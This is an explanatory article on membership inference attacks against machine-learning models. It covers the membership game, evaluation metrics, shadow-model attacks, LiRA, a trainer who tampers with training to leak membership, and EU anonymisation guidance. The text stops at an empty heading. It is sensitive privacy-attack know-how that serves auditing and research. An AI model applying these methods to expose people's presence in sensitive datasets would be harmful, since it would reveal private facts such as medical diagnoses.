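# Membership inference with shadow models, and the 0-hop and 2-hop attacks on graph neural networks

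## What membership inference asks and how success is measured

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. The attacker usually has the record already.

A hospital might train a model on the records of its HIV patients to predict who will respond to a drug, and let outside doctors query it. Someone who has a colleague's blood results and can show that the colleague's record was in the training data would learn the diagnosis, even though no record ever left the hospital. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) gives the similar example of health analytics, where knowing that a person was in a study's patient group can reveal their condition. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla) gives an example from social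 and medical research, in which a scientist samples part of a population network to study the spread of a disease and trains a model on the sample. Outsiders may be able to see much of the wider network, but who was chosen for the study stays private.

In other settings, revealing membership harms nobody, as when an attacker proves that a photograph of a lorry was in a public image collection. Much of the research still uses such collections because they give a convenient baseline for how models behave on their training data.

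The model under attack is the *target model*. A record in its training data is a *member*, and any other record is a *non-member*.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets out one version, which runs as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains the target model on it.
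2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands the record and its correct label to the attacker.
4. The attacker may query the target model and may draw more records from the same population, and then guesses "member" or "non-member".
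5. The attacker wins if the guess matches the coin.

Because the coin is fair, blind guessing is right half the time. The second permission in step 4 is substantial. Many attacks need it because the attacker uses the extra records to train imitations of the target, known as shadow models. Other attacks, including the simplest one below, do not need it.

In Yeom and colleagues' version of the game, the challenger draws from the whole population on tails, so a supposed non-member may happen to be a member. They wanted the attacker to gain an advantage only from the model. If the tails draw excluded the training set, an attacker who knew that some records were more likely than others to enter a training set could beat chance without querying the model. In a large population, the tails draw so rarely picks a member that the difference hardly matters in practice.

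### What the attacker sees

A classifier returns *posteriors*, one probability for each class, which add up to one. The hospital's model might give a patient 0.90 for "responds", 0.07 for "responds in part" and 0.03 for "does not respond".

Anyone with the posteriors and the correct label can compute the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. If the patient did respond, the loss is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. The loss would be 0.01 if that probability were 0.99, and 1.20 if it were 0.30. A low loss means the model was confident in the right answer, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct class nears zero.

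An attacker with *black-box access* can send queries and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's parameters. White-box access adds the parameters or the model's internal activations. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attacks that use confidence scores from those that use only the predicted label, and considers the score-based attacks the strongest practical ones.

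### Why training records stand out

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss on the training records. Each step directly raises the probability of the correct class for members, and raises it for non-members only to the extent that they resemble members. Carlini and colleagues note that a sufficiently large network, trained for enough steps, classifies its whole training set correctly. Networks can even fit randomly assigned labels, which they have to memorise because there is no pattern to learn.

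The resulting gap is usually called overfitting. It is measured by the *generalisation error*, which is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records. Yeom and colleagues related this error to an attacker's success, which they measured by *membership advantage*, the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the FPR is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives an advantage of effectively 1.

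Their proof needs only a very crude attack. Suppose the loss can never exceed some bound B. The attacker queries the model, computes the loss, and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Over many rounds, the share of non-members who get that answer is their average loss divided by B, and the same holds for members. Subtracting one from the other gives

advantage = generalisation error / B.

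The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, so B is 1. The attacker then calls every correctly classified record a member, and the advantage is the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. If a model classifies 100% of its training records and 92% of new ones correctly, this simple attack has an advantage of 0.08. Cross-entropy loss has no upper bound, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Attackers commonly choose a cut-off instead and call a record a member if its loss is below it.

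Overfitting is thus enough for leakage but not required, as Yeom and colleagues showed with a dishonest trainer who tampers with training. For each training record, the trainer uses a secret key to scramble the features into a meaningless input, attaches a label that also depends on the key, and adds the result to the training data. Anyone with the key can later scramble a record in the same way, query the model and check whether it returns the expected label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs. When Yeom and colleagues built this into deep image classifiers, the attacker recovered membership however well the model generalised, and the classifiers lost little accuracy.

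Few trainers are likely to conspire to leak their own data, but Khosla found that the link can fail without any conspiracy. In models that learn from graphs, the advantage could rise or fall independently of the gap between training and test accuracy. A large gap is therefore good evidence of leakage, but a small gap is weak evidence of safety.

### Accuracy, AUC and true positives at a low false positive rate

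Most attacks produce a score for each record, and the attacker labels a record a member if its score passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the attacker labels fewer records as members. Measures of success differ mainly in how they treat the choice of threshold.

*Accuracy* is the share of guesses that are correct when an attack is tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. It equals (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so at a given threshold it carries the same information as membership advantage. For example, an advantage of 0.2 corresponds to an accuracy of 60%. When an attack outputs scores, Khosla reports the largest advantage over all thresholds.

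*AUC* does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. It is also the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

*TPR at low FPR* is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies while mistaking no more than a small share of non-members, such as 1% or 0.1%, for members.

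An experiment by Carlini and colleagues shows how much these can differ. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept another 25,000 as non-members. They took the standard precautions against overfitting, and the model reached 92% accuracy on new pictures. The loss cut-off attack then guessed membership correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

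The attacker has most reason to say "member" for the pictures with the lowest loss. Among the lowest 1%, roughly 500 of the 50,000 pictures, only 48% were members, so labeling them all as members was slightly less accurate than guessing at random. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. If the attacker may wrongly label 0.1% of non-members as members, which is 25 pictures, the TPR is 0%. The attack did no better than chance until the FPR reached 20%, or 5,000 false positives.

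This is because some pictures are easy, such as a typical photograph of a car, and get a very low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Very low losses therefore come from both members and non-members. A very high loss is stronger evidence that a picture is a non-member, because training would have lowered it. The attack is good at recognising non-members, and nearly all of its 60% comes from doing so. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in most attacks that apply one cut-off to every record, which cannot reliably tell an easy non-member from a hard member.

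The difference is large for the hospital's patients. Suppose the hospital trained its model on 1,000 of a city's million residents, and an attack has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 20%, again giving 60% accuracy. The attacker accuses 400 patients and 199,800 other people, so about one accusation in 500 is right. An attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1% has an accuracy of about 52%, but it accuses 50 patients and 999 other people, so about one accusation in 21 is right. Many people would find the second attack much more alarming.

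Carlini and colleagues show the problem with accuracy using two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Their accuracy is identical, but among 100,000 users the first exposes 100 people with certainty and the second exposes nobody. AUC does not solve this problem, because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50% that no sensible attacker would accept. Accuracy can also misrank real attacks. In the same paper, the loss cut-off attack had 59.5% accuracy but failed at low false positive rates, where another attack with only 53.5% accuracy found more members.

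The stricter measure is less reliable when there are few non-members to test. With 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means one record, so a single odd score can change the result. Training a new model for each round of the game would take too many models to give a reasonable estimate, so researchers usually test many records against a few target models. With small datasets, they often have to use a less strict FPR or AUC instead. An AUC well above 0.5 is still evidence that the model treats members differently on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient is exposed.

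### Audits and the law

Membership inference can be a breach in itself, but people also use it to measure leakage in their own models. Carlini and colleagues call it by far the most common way to audit a trained model, partly because other techniques require changes to the training process. Auditors can also use it to check the guarantees of differential privacy, a family of training methods that put a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record.

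Membership inference is a good place to begin an audit because a model that resists it is probably also a hard target for more ambitious attacks, which try to reconstruct whole training records or fill in a missing field of a partly known record. Yeom and colleagues proved that an attacker who is better at filling in fields for people in the training data than for people outside it can turn that advantage into an advantage at membership inference. They had no comparable result in the other direction. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) describes how reconstruction attacks can also use membership inference to rule out unlikely candidates.

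It is hard to establish that a model resists membership inference, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much the model leaks. Bai and colleagues compared a range of attacks on image models trained first on a large general dataset and then on a smaller specialized one, and no single attack captured all the risk. Most of the score-based attacks grew weaker as the specialized dataset grew. But on a set of medical images with many examples per class, a white-box attack in which the attacker had every training record except the one being tested did considerably better than the black-box attacks.

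European regulators now have to weigh this sort of evidence when deciding whether an AI model is anonymous and so falls outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December. Under the opinion, authorities decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must both be "insignificant". The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Developers can include resistance to state-of-the-art attacks in their evidence, and webinar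 slides by the EDPB secretariat (2025) list membership inference among the attacks to test against. The opinion's executive summary gives no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so it leaves open which TPR, at which FPR, would be too high.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft open for comment until 30 October 2026, resemble the membership inference game more closely. One of their three criteria for anonymous data, "No Inference", rules out conclusions that concern an identifiable person, may affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on that person's own data. An assessor can check this dependence by comparing two versions of the released data, one produced with the person's record and one without. If a conclusion about the person follows equally well from both, it comes from a pattern in the population. For example, a bank may learn from old loans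 that a new applicant is likely to default, but this conclusion does not count against the anonymity of the old data.

Membership cannot be treated as a population pattern in this way, because it concerns whether a particular record is present. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, membership inference can violate the draft's criterion even if the attacker learns nothing else about the person. Under the draft, a violation does not automatically turn the data into personal data, but the assessor must then look further, in particular at whether anyone could use the result to single out an individual.

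## How shadow models train an attack classifier

The loss cut-off attack doesn't specify where to put the cut-off. An attacker who knew some of the target model's members and non-members could compare their losses and pick a value in between, but most attackers know neither. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, solved this by having the attacker train *shadow models* that imitate the target. The attacker chooses the shadow models' training data and so knows which records are members. If the shadow models behave on their training records much as the target does on its own, the attacker can use them to learn how outputs for members differ from outputs for non-members, then look for the same differences in the target's outputs.

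### The procedure

The attacker has black-box access to the target model and knows either its architecture and training algorithm or which commercial service trained it. In the latter case, the attacker can use the same service to train the shadow models without knowing what kind of model it builds.

1. Obtain a *shadow dataset*, with records in the same format as the target's training data and from a similar population.
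2. For each shadow model, draw a training set at random, and an equally large held-out set that shares no records with it. Different shadow models may share records.
3. Train each shadow model on its training set, copying the target's training as closely as possible.
4. Query each shadow model with its own training records and its own held-out records. Label the resulting posteriors "in" for training records and "out" for held-out ones.
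5. Pool the labelled posteriors from all the shadow models, then divide them by the correct class of the record.
6. For each class, train an *attack classifier* that takes posteriors and predicts "in" or "out".
7. Query the target with the record of interest and give the posteriors to the attack classifier for that record's class. The classifier returns a probability that the record is a member.

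With twenty shadow models, each with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, steps 4 and 5 produce 400,000 labelled examples, or about 4,000 per attack classifier if there are 100 classes. The same record can be "in" for one shadow model and "out" for another, so the classifier cannot succeed by memorising records and has to find a difference in the posteriors.

Shokri and colleagues trained one attack classifier per class because posteriors depend heavily on the correct class. For patients who respond to the drug, the hospital's model from the previous section might give the correct outcome a probability of about 0.9 whether or not it trained on them, because such patients are common. For a rare outcome, it might give 0.8 for members and 0.4 for non-members. A single rule for both outcomes would do badly on at least one.

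The attack classifier is an ordinary model. Shokri and colleagues used a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and their attack also worked when they used Google's service to train the classifier.

### Where the shadow data come from

An attacker who has real records from the same population as the target model's training data can train the shadow models on them. Shokri and colleagues assumed that none of these records were in the target's training set, which is the hardest case for the attacker. They also tried three alternatives for attackers who lack such records.

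An attacker can train shadow models on noisy real data, which resembles the target model's training data but contains errors or comes from a slightly different population. The experimenters simulated this by replacing 10% or 20% of the features in real records with random values.

Another source of shadow training data is population statistics. An attacker who knows what share of shoppers buy each product can generate synthetic shoppers by sampling each purchase independently with that probability. The synthetic records have realistic purchase rates but no correlations between products, so a shopper who buys dog food is no more likely than anyone else to buy a dog lead.

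An attacker with neither records nor statistics can generate shadow data by querying the target. They pick a class, start from a random record and query the target with it. They then change some features at random, query again, and keep the new version unless the target's probability for the chosen class has fallen. In the experiment on shopping data, the search began by changing 128 of the 600 features at a time and halved that number after about ten failures in a row, down to a minimum of four. Once the chosen class was the most probable one and its probability exceeded 0.2, the search could add the record to the shadow dataset, and did so with a chance equal to that probability.

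The target classifies all the records from this search with some confidence. The shadow model's training records and held-out records both come from the search, so both tend to produce confident predictions. The attack classifier therefore can't just learn to call every confident prediction a member. It has to distinguish confidently classified training records from confidently classified records that the shadow model did not train on.

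The search took 156 queries per record on average, so the 30,000 records in the experiment required about 4.7 million. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pointed out that commercial services charge per query and might notice such traffic. They also found the search practical only for records made up of yes/no features. Shokri and colleagues themselves doubted that it would work for high-resolution images, because a random walk is unlikely to reach an image the target model classifies with high confidence.

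### The original experiments

Shokri and colleagues attacked models they trained themselves and models from two commercial services, Google Prediction API and Amazon ML. They were the first to show that customers of such services could be exposing their training data. Google retired its service in April 2018.

The main test used the shopping histories of 197,324 people, each reduced to 600 yes/no features for products. The experimenters grouped the shoppers by shopping style, using between 2 and 100 styles, and trained models on 10,000 shoppers to predict the style. They also used visits to places in Bangkok from the social network Foursquare, hospital stays in Texas, census records, handwritten digits (MNIST) and the CIFAR photographs. They trained 100 shadow models for each CIFAR attack and fewer for the other attacks.

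The table gives the results against models from Google's service. Precision is the share of records the attack labels as members that are members. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

| Data and task | Shadow models | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, 2 income groups | 20 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
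| Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 50 | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
| Bangkok locations, 30 classes | 60 | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.678 |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 procedures | 10 | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Shopping, 2 styles | 20 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Shopping, 10 styles | 20 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Shopping, 20 styles | 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Shopping, 50 styles | 20 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
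| Shopping, 100 styles | 20 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |

The hospital result is the most worrying for privacy. The records came from 67,330 stays and included diagnoses such as schizophrenia and causes of injury such as suicide attempts or drug misuse. The model predicted each patient's main procedure. The attack's precision varied a lot between procedures. It was above 0.7 for half of them and above 0.85 for more than 20.

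Against the shopping model with 100 styles, the attack found 99.4% of the members with a precision of 0.935. The test had equal numbers of members and non-members, so these results imply an FPR of about 7%. That precision is very good for a balanced test, but among the previous section's 1,000 patients in a city of a million, only about one in 70 of the attack's membership predictions would be correct. Precision depends on how common members are among the people tested, so Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the TPR and FPR.

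The attack improved as the number of shopping styles rose. Shokri and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of classes, since a model with more classes outputs more numbers and has to store more information about its training data. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew, from 1.5 percentage points with 2 styles to 34 with 100, so we can't separate the two causes using the shopping results alone.

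Overfitting only partly explained the attack's success. When Amazon's service trained for 100 passes over the same shopping data, its model had a gap of 50 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 34 for Google's. Yet the attack's median precision across classes was lower against Amazon's model (0.84) than against Google's (0.94). With Amazon's default settings, it was 0.74. The kind of model evidently matters too, though the experimenters could not see what kind either company had used.

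The substitutes for real shadow data worked well. On the location data, the attack's precision fell only from 0.678 to 0.666 with 10% noise in the shadow data, and to 0.613 with 20%. On the shopping data with 100 styles, the attack reached a precision of 0.795 and found 99.1% of members using shadow data generated from population statistics, which implies a false positive rate of about 26%. With shadow data generated by querying the target, precision was 0.896, but the attack found only 52.6% of members.

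That last result appears in the paper's introduction as an "accuracy" of 90%. By the definition in the previous section, its accuracy is closer to 73%, because the attack missed nearly half the members. The attack's accuracy is about 87% with population statistics and about 96% with real data. An attacker who cares most about avoiding false positives would still prefer the attack that uses queries, which mislabeled only about 6% of non-members as members.

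### When the attack's premises fail

The method needs shadow data that resemble the target's data, shadow training that resembles the target's training, and outputs that differ between members and non-members.

If the shadow data are unrealistic, the attack classifier learns how a model treats the wrong kind of record. The query-based attack on the shopping model had this problem with rare shopping styles. Some styles had fewer than 30 of the 10,000 training records, and the target model never assigned them high enough confidence for the search to find realistic examples. For a few of these styles, the attack's precision was below 0.1, much worse than guessing.

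If the shadow models' training doesn't match the target model's, the attack classifier may correctly associate high confidence with membership but use the wrong cutoff. Suppose the hospital stopped training early, and its model gives members a probability of about 0.85 for the correct class. If the attacker trains the shadow models for much longer, their members might get 0.99 and their non-members 0.85. The attack classifier would then label almost every patient in the hospital's training data a non-member. With too little shadow training, it would label too many non-members as members. Training the shadow models on the same commercial service as the target largely avoids this problem. Salem and colleagues also found that some mismatches in data and architecture do little harm to the attack, as a later section describes.

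Even perfect shadow models don't help an attacker if the target model's outputs don't differ between training records and new ones. The census model was almost exactly as accurate on new records as on its training records, and the attack did no better than guessing. The model also had only two classes, whose probabilities add up to one, so the attacker effectively saw a single number.

Hiding some of the probabilities does little to weaken the attack. Shokri and colleagues trained their own neural network on the shopping data, and their attack on it was 92% accurate, even when the network returned only its three largest probabilities. Accuracy was 89% with only the largest probability and 66% with just the predicted class. The predicted class still helped the attack because the network made different mistakes on members and non-members.

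Before attacking the target, an attacker can set aside some shadow records and test whether the attack classifier can tell "in" from "out" on them. This test does not reveal a mismatch between the shadow models and the target, so the classifier could do very well on the shadow models and still fail on the target. An attacker who knows no real members would have no way to notice. A company auditing its own model can check for this failure because it has the membership list.

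An attack model can also learn from signals other than posteriors. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same procedure to the power consumption of small devices that run a model. The attacker puts shadow models on the device, measures its power use while it processes "in" and "out" records, and finds when the two groups differ most. The attack model then learns from these measurements.

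### One shadow model and one attack classifier

Training dozens of shadow models and an attack classifier for every class takes a lot of computation. Salem and colleagues reduced the method to one shadow model and one attack classifier. Their version has three stages.

1. *Shadow model training.* The attacker splits the shadow dataset in half and trains one shadow model on one of the halves.
2. *Attack classifier training.* The attacker queries the shadow model with both halves. For each record they keep only the three largest posteriors, in order from high to low, and label them "in" or "out". If the model has only two classes, they keep both posteriors. They train a single attack classifier on the results.
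3. *Membership inference.* The attacker queries the target with the record of interest, sorts and trims its posteriors in the same way, and gives them to the attack classifier.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this attack reached a precision of 0.95 and found 95% of members. The original method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, had the same precision and found 94%. Salem and colleagues varied the number of shadow models from 1 to 10 on four datasets and found that the extra models made no significant difference. Keeping more than three posteriors rarely helped either.

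These conditions made members easy to detect, because the CIFAR-100 target classified only 22% of new photographs correctly, 78 points below its training accuracy. On the census data, where the gap was 2 points, precision was around 0.5. The comparison shows that one shadow model is enough to find a large, uniform difference between members and non-members. It is weak evidence about subtler differences, and attacks that judge each record separately do benefit from many shadow models.

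Sorting the probabilities lets one attack classifier serve every class. In an unsorted list, the first number might be the probability of "aeroplane" for one model and of "responds" for another. In a sorted list, it is always the model's highest probability, however many classes there are. The attacker also no longer needs to know the record's correct class, which Salem and colleagues note can be hard to obtain for biomedical data.

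Sorting the posteriors removes information about which class the model favoured and whether it was right. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) describes the same weakness in attacks that use entropy, a measure of how spread out the posteriors are. If a model is certain of its answer, the entropy is zero and the sorted posteriors are the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The lost information is useful because an overfitted model classifies nearly all of its training records correctly, so a wrong answer is strong evidence of a non-member.

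In a later version of the one-shadow attack, *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the attack classifier the posteriors and a yes/no indicator of whether the prediction was correct. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct class again.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker wants to find out who was in the hospital's training data and has six comparable patient records. The attacker trains a shadow model on three of these records and holds out the other three. Real attacks use thousands of records, but six are enough to show how the rule arises. Each posterior lists the probabilities of "responds", "responds in part" and "does not respond", in that order.

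| Shadow record | Label | Actual outcome | Posteriors | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | responds | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 |
| 2 | in | does not respond | 0.02, 0.04, 0.94 | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 |
| 3 | in | responds in part | 0.06, 0.91, 0.03 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 |
| 4 | out | responds | 0.72, 0.20, 0.08 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.08 |
| 5 | out | responds in part | 0.55, 0.38, 0.07 | 0.55, 0.38, 0.07 |
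| 6 | out | does not respond | 0.05, 0.12, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.12, 0.05 |

The largest posterior is at least 0.91 for every "in" record and at most 0.83 for every "out" record. A simple attack classifier would put its cut-off halfway between, at 0.87, and call a record a member if its largest posterior is higher.

The attacker now queries the hospital's real model about two people. The first, Anna, responded to the drug, and the model returns posteriors of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 for her. The largest is above 0.87, so the attacker classifies her as a member. This is correct, because Anna was in the training data.

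Ben did not respond to the drug, but the model confidently predicts that he did, with posteriors of 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest is also above 0.87, so the attack classifier again labels him a member, even though he was never in the training data. Once the posteriors are sorted, the model's confident mistake looks like a memorised answer.

An attacker who knew Ben's outcome could have avoided this error. Among the shadow records, the probability of the correct class separates "in" from "out" at the same cut-off of 0.87. Ben's probability is only 0.02, so the attacker would have classified him as a non-member. But even an attacker who knows the outcome could misclassify a non-member with a very typical case. The correct outcome might get a probability of 0.96, and both rules would classify that person as a member.

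### An attack with no shadow model

Salem and colleagues also tested an attack that requires no training. The attacker queries the target model and predicts "member" if the largest posterior is above a cut-off. Unlike Yeom and colleagues' loss attack, this does not require knowing the correct class.

Without shadow models, the attacker needs another way to choose the cut-off. Salem and colleagues generated 1,000 random inputs, such as images made of random pixels, and queried the target with them. They assumed that random inputs behave like non-members, and set the cut-off so that 10% of the random inputs had a largest posterior above it. If the assumption held exactly, the attack would wrongly classify 10% of non-members as members.

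The largest posterior alone separated members from non-members well, with an AUC above 0.8 on several datasets. With a cut-off set from the posteriors of random inputs, the attack did only slightly worse than the shadow-model attacks on most datasets, mainly in precision. On CIFAR-100, random images got posteriors much like those of real non-members. The attack did poorly on the shopping data with 10 styles. The method also could not produce random inputs for the census records or newsgroup posts, because it was unclear what range of values to draw from. No single fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, worked for every dataset.

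In the worked example, any cut-off below 0.93 would give the same two verdicts as the shadow model, including the wrong one about Ben. The shadow model provides evidence about where the cut-off should be.

### How much the attack classifier matters

A neural attack classifier may add little over a simple cut-off. Song and Mittal kept the shadow model but replaced the attack classifier with one cut-off per class on the probability of the correct class. They chose each cut-off to separate the shadow model's training and held-out records as accurately as possible. For a model of the Texas hospital data, this attack was 67.8% accurate, compared with 63.0% for an earlier neural attack classifier. A single cut-off for all classes was 64.7% accurate. The neural classifier was more accurate by half a percentage point on the shopping data and by a few points on a location dataset.

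Song and Mittal warn that a neural attack classifier with a badly chosen size or learning rate can understate leakage. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) treats the shadow-model attack as a loss threshold that depends on the record's class. On this view, the attack's main limitation is that it adjusts for the class but not for how hard the particular record is. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) likewise attributes the signal to the statistical difference between members' and non-members' outputs, rather than to the complexity of the attack classifier.

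*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a comparison of all three attacks on a more modern CIFAR-100 model. The original shadow-model attack was 63.0% accurate, the one-shadow version 73.6% and the version without shadow models 75.1%. The original may have done worst because it divides its examples among 100 attack classifiers. An attack using Song and Mittal's best score, a form of entropy that takes the correct class into account, was 80.3% accurate with cut-offs learned from shadow models.

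On ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the target's training and test accuracy differed by only 4.5 points. All three older attacks were between 50% and 51% accurate, so an auditor who used only them would have missed the leakage. The entropy score detected it, with 56.1% accuracy using cut-offs from shadow models and 63.0% when Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the target's true membership list.

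The shadow-model method is still widely used. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) counts 7,083 citations of the original paper. In *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues use shadow models and an attack classifier to check whether a model still shows signs of records that its owner has tried to remove. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) includes the shadow-model attack in a test of AI agents that audit medical systems, because an agent can run it from a command line without access to the model's internals. The paper acknowledges that the true risk may be higher than the attack indicates.

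The shortfall is largest at low false positive rates. Bai and colleagues ran the one-shadow attack on image models they had adapted to CIFAR-100. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 37% of members when the model had trained on 8 photographs per class. With 128 per class, it found 1%, the same as guessing, while an attack that tests each record separately using 64 shadow models still found 31%.

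## Using shadow models to judge each record separately

Suppose the attacker asks about two more of the hospital's patients, Carla and David. Both responded to the drug, and the target model gives each of them a probability of 0.951 for the correct class. This is above the attack classifier's cut-off of 0.87, so the classifier labels both as members.

David's case is typical, and almost any model trained on comparable patients would give his outcome a probability of about 0.94. Carla's case is unusual, so models trained without her record give the correct outcome a probability of about 0.30, while models trained with it give about 0.90. The target's 0.951 is therefore strong evidence that Carla is a member, but almost no evidence about whether David is.

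The attack classifier can't tell them apart because it receives the same numbers for both. A separate classifier for each class doesn't help either, because both records belong to the same class. The attacker needs to know what models output for Carla's record in particular, both when they were trained on it and when they weren't, and shadow models can provide this.

Carlini and colleagues showed how much records differ. They trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and recorded the loss on individual pictures. Some pictures had a high loss when a model had not trained on them and a very low loss when it had. Others had a low loss either way, and some kept a fairly high loss even after training.

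### LiRA

Carlini and colleagues built the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) on this observation. It works as follows for one record.

1. Draw many random training sets from the shadow dataset. Add the record to half of them and leave it out of the rest. Train a shadow model on each set, which gives equal numbers of "in" models and "out" models.
2. Query every shadow model with the record and note *p*, the probability of the correct class. Convert it to φ(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as the logit.
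3. Calculate the mean and variance of φ(*p*) for the in models, and again for the out models. Each pair defines a Gaussian, or bell curve.
4. Query the target with the record and convert its probability in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at the target's value by the height of the "out" curve there. Predict "member" if this likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, putting a threshold on this ratio finds the most true positives at any given false positive rate. Strictly, the attacker should compare how likely all the target model's parameters are when it is trained with the record and when it is trained without it. Nobody can calculate that for a neural network, so LiRA uses only the model's output on the record.

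Taking the logit of the probabilities makes the bell curves fit. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, and the cross-entropy loss is badly skewed. The logit spreads out the high values, turning 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the results were roughly Gaussian.

For Carla and David, the shadow models might give these values:

| | Mean of in models | Mean of out models | Standard deviation (both) | Target's value | Likelihood ratio |
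|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2.97 | over 2,000 |
| David | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.97 | just over 1.05 |

The attacker still has to combine the ratio with how likely membership was beforehand. If the hospital trained on one in every thousand residents and the attacker knows nothing else about Carla, the odds that she is a member rise from 1 to 999 to a little over 2 to 1, a probability of about 70%. David's probability remains about one in a thousand.

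Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same image models, using 256 shadow models. The table shows some of the results. The "midpoint" attack, which other researchers published in 2019, also uses shadow models to set a separate cut-off for each record, roughly halfway between the average losses of the in and out models.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
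|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss cut-off | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Song and Mittal's entropy score | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Midpoint | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

LiRA is only a few percentage points more accurate than a loss cut-off, and the midpoint attack is less accurate. At a low false positive rate, however, both attacks that judge records separately do much better than the others.

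Carlini and colleagues also added LiRA's components one at a time on CIFAR-10. Switching the midpoint attack from losses to logits raised the TPR from 1.7% to 1.9%, and fitting Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Finally, querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture raised it to 8.4%, because the target had trained on such copies.

The Gaussians matter because they let the attacker estimate the probability of very rare events. An attacker who only counts how many out models were as confident as the target can't aim for a false positive rate below one divided by the number of out models, which is about 0.8% with 128 models. A fitted Gaussian extends beyond the observed values, so it can estimate lower rates, but the accuracy of those estimates depends on how closely the values follow a Gaussian distribution.

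The shadow models also show which records are most exposed. Carlini and colleagues measured a record's exposure as the distance between the two means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. Carla would score 1.75 and David 0.2. When they added 1,000 unusual pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set, those with random wrong labels were much more exposed than ordinary pictures. They also found pairs of models with the same gap between training and test accuracy where one model was 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

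### RMIA and BASE

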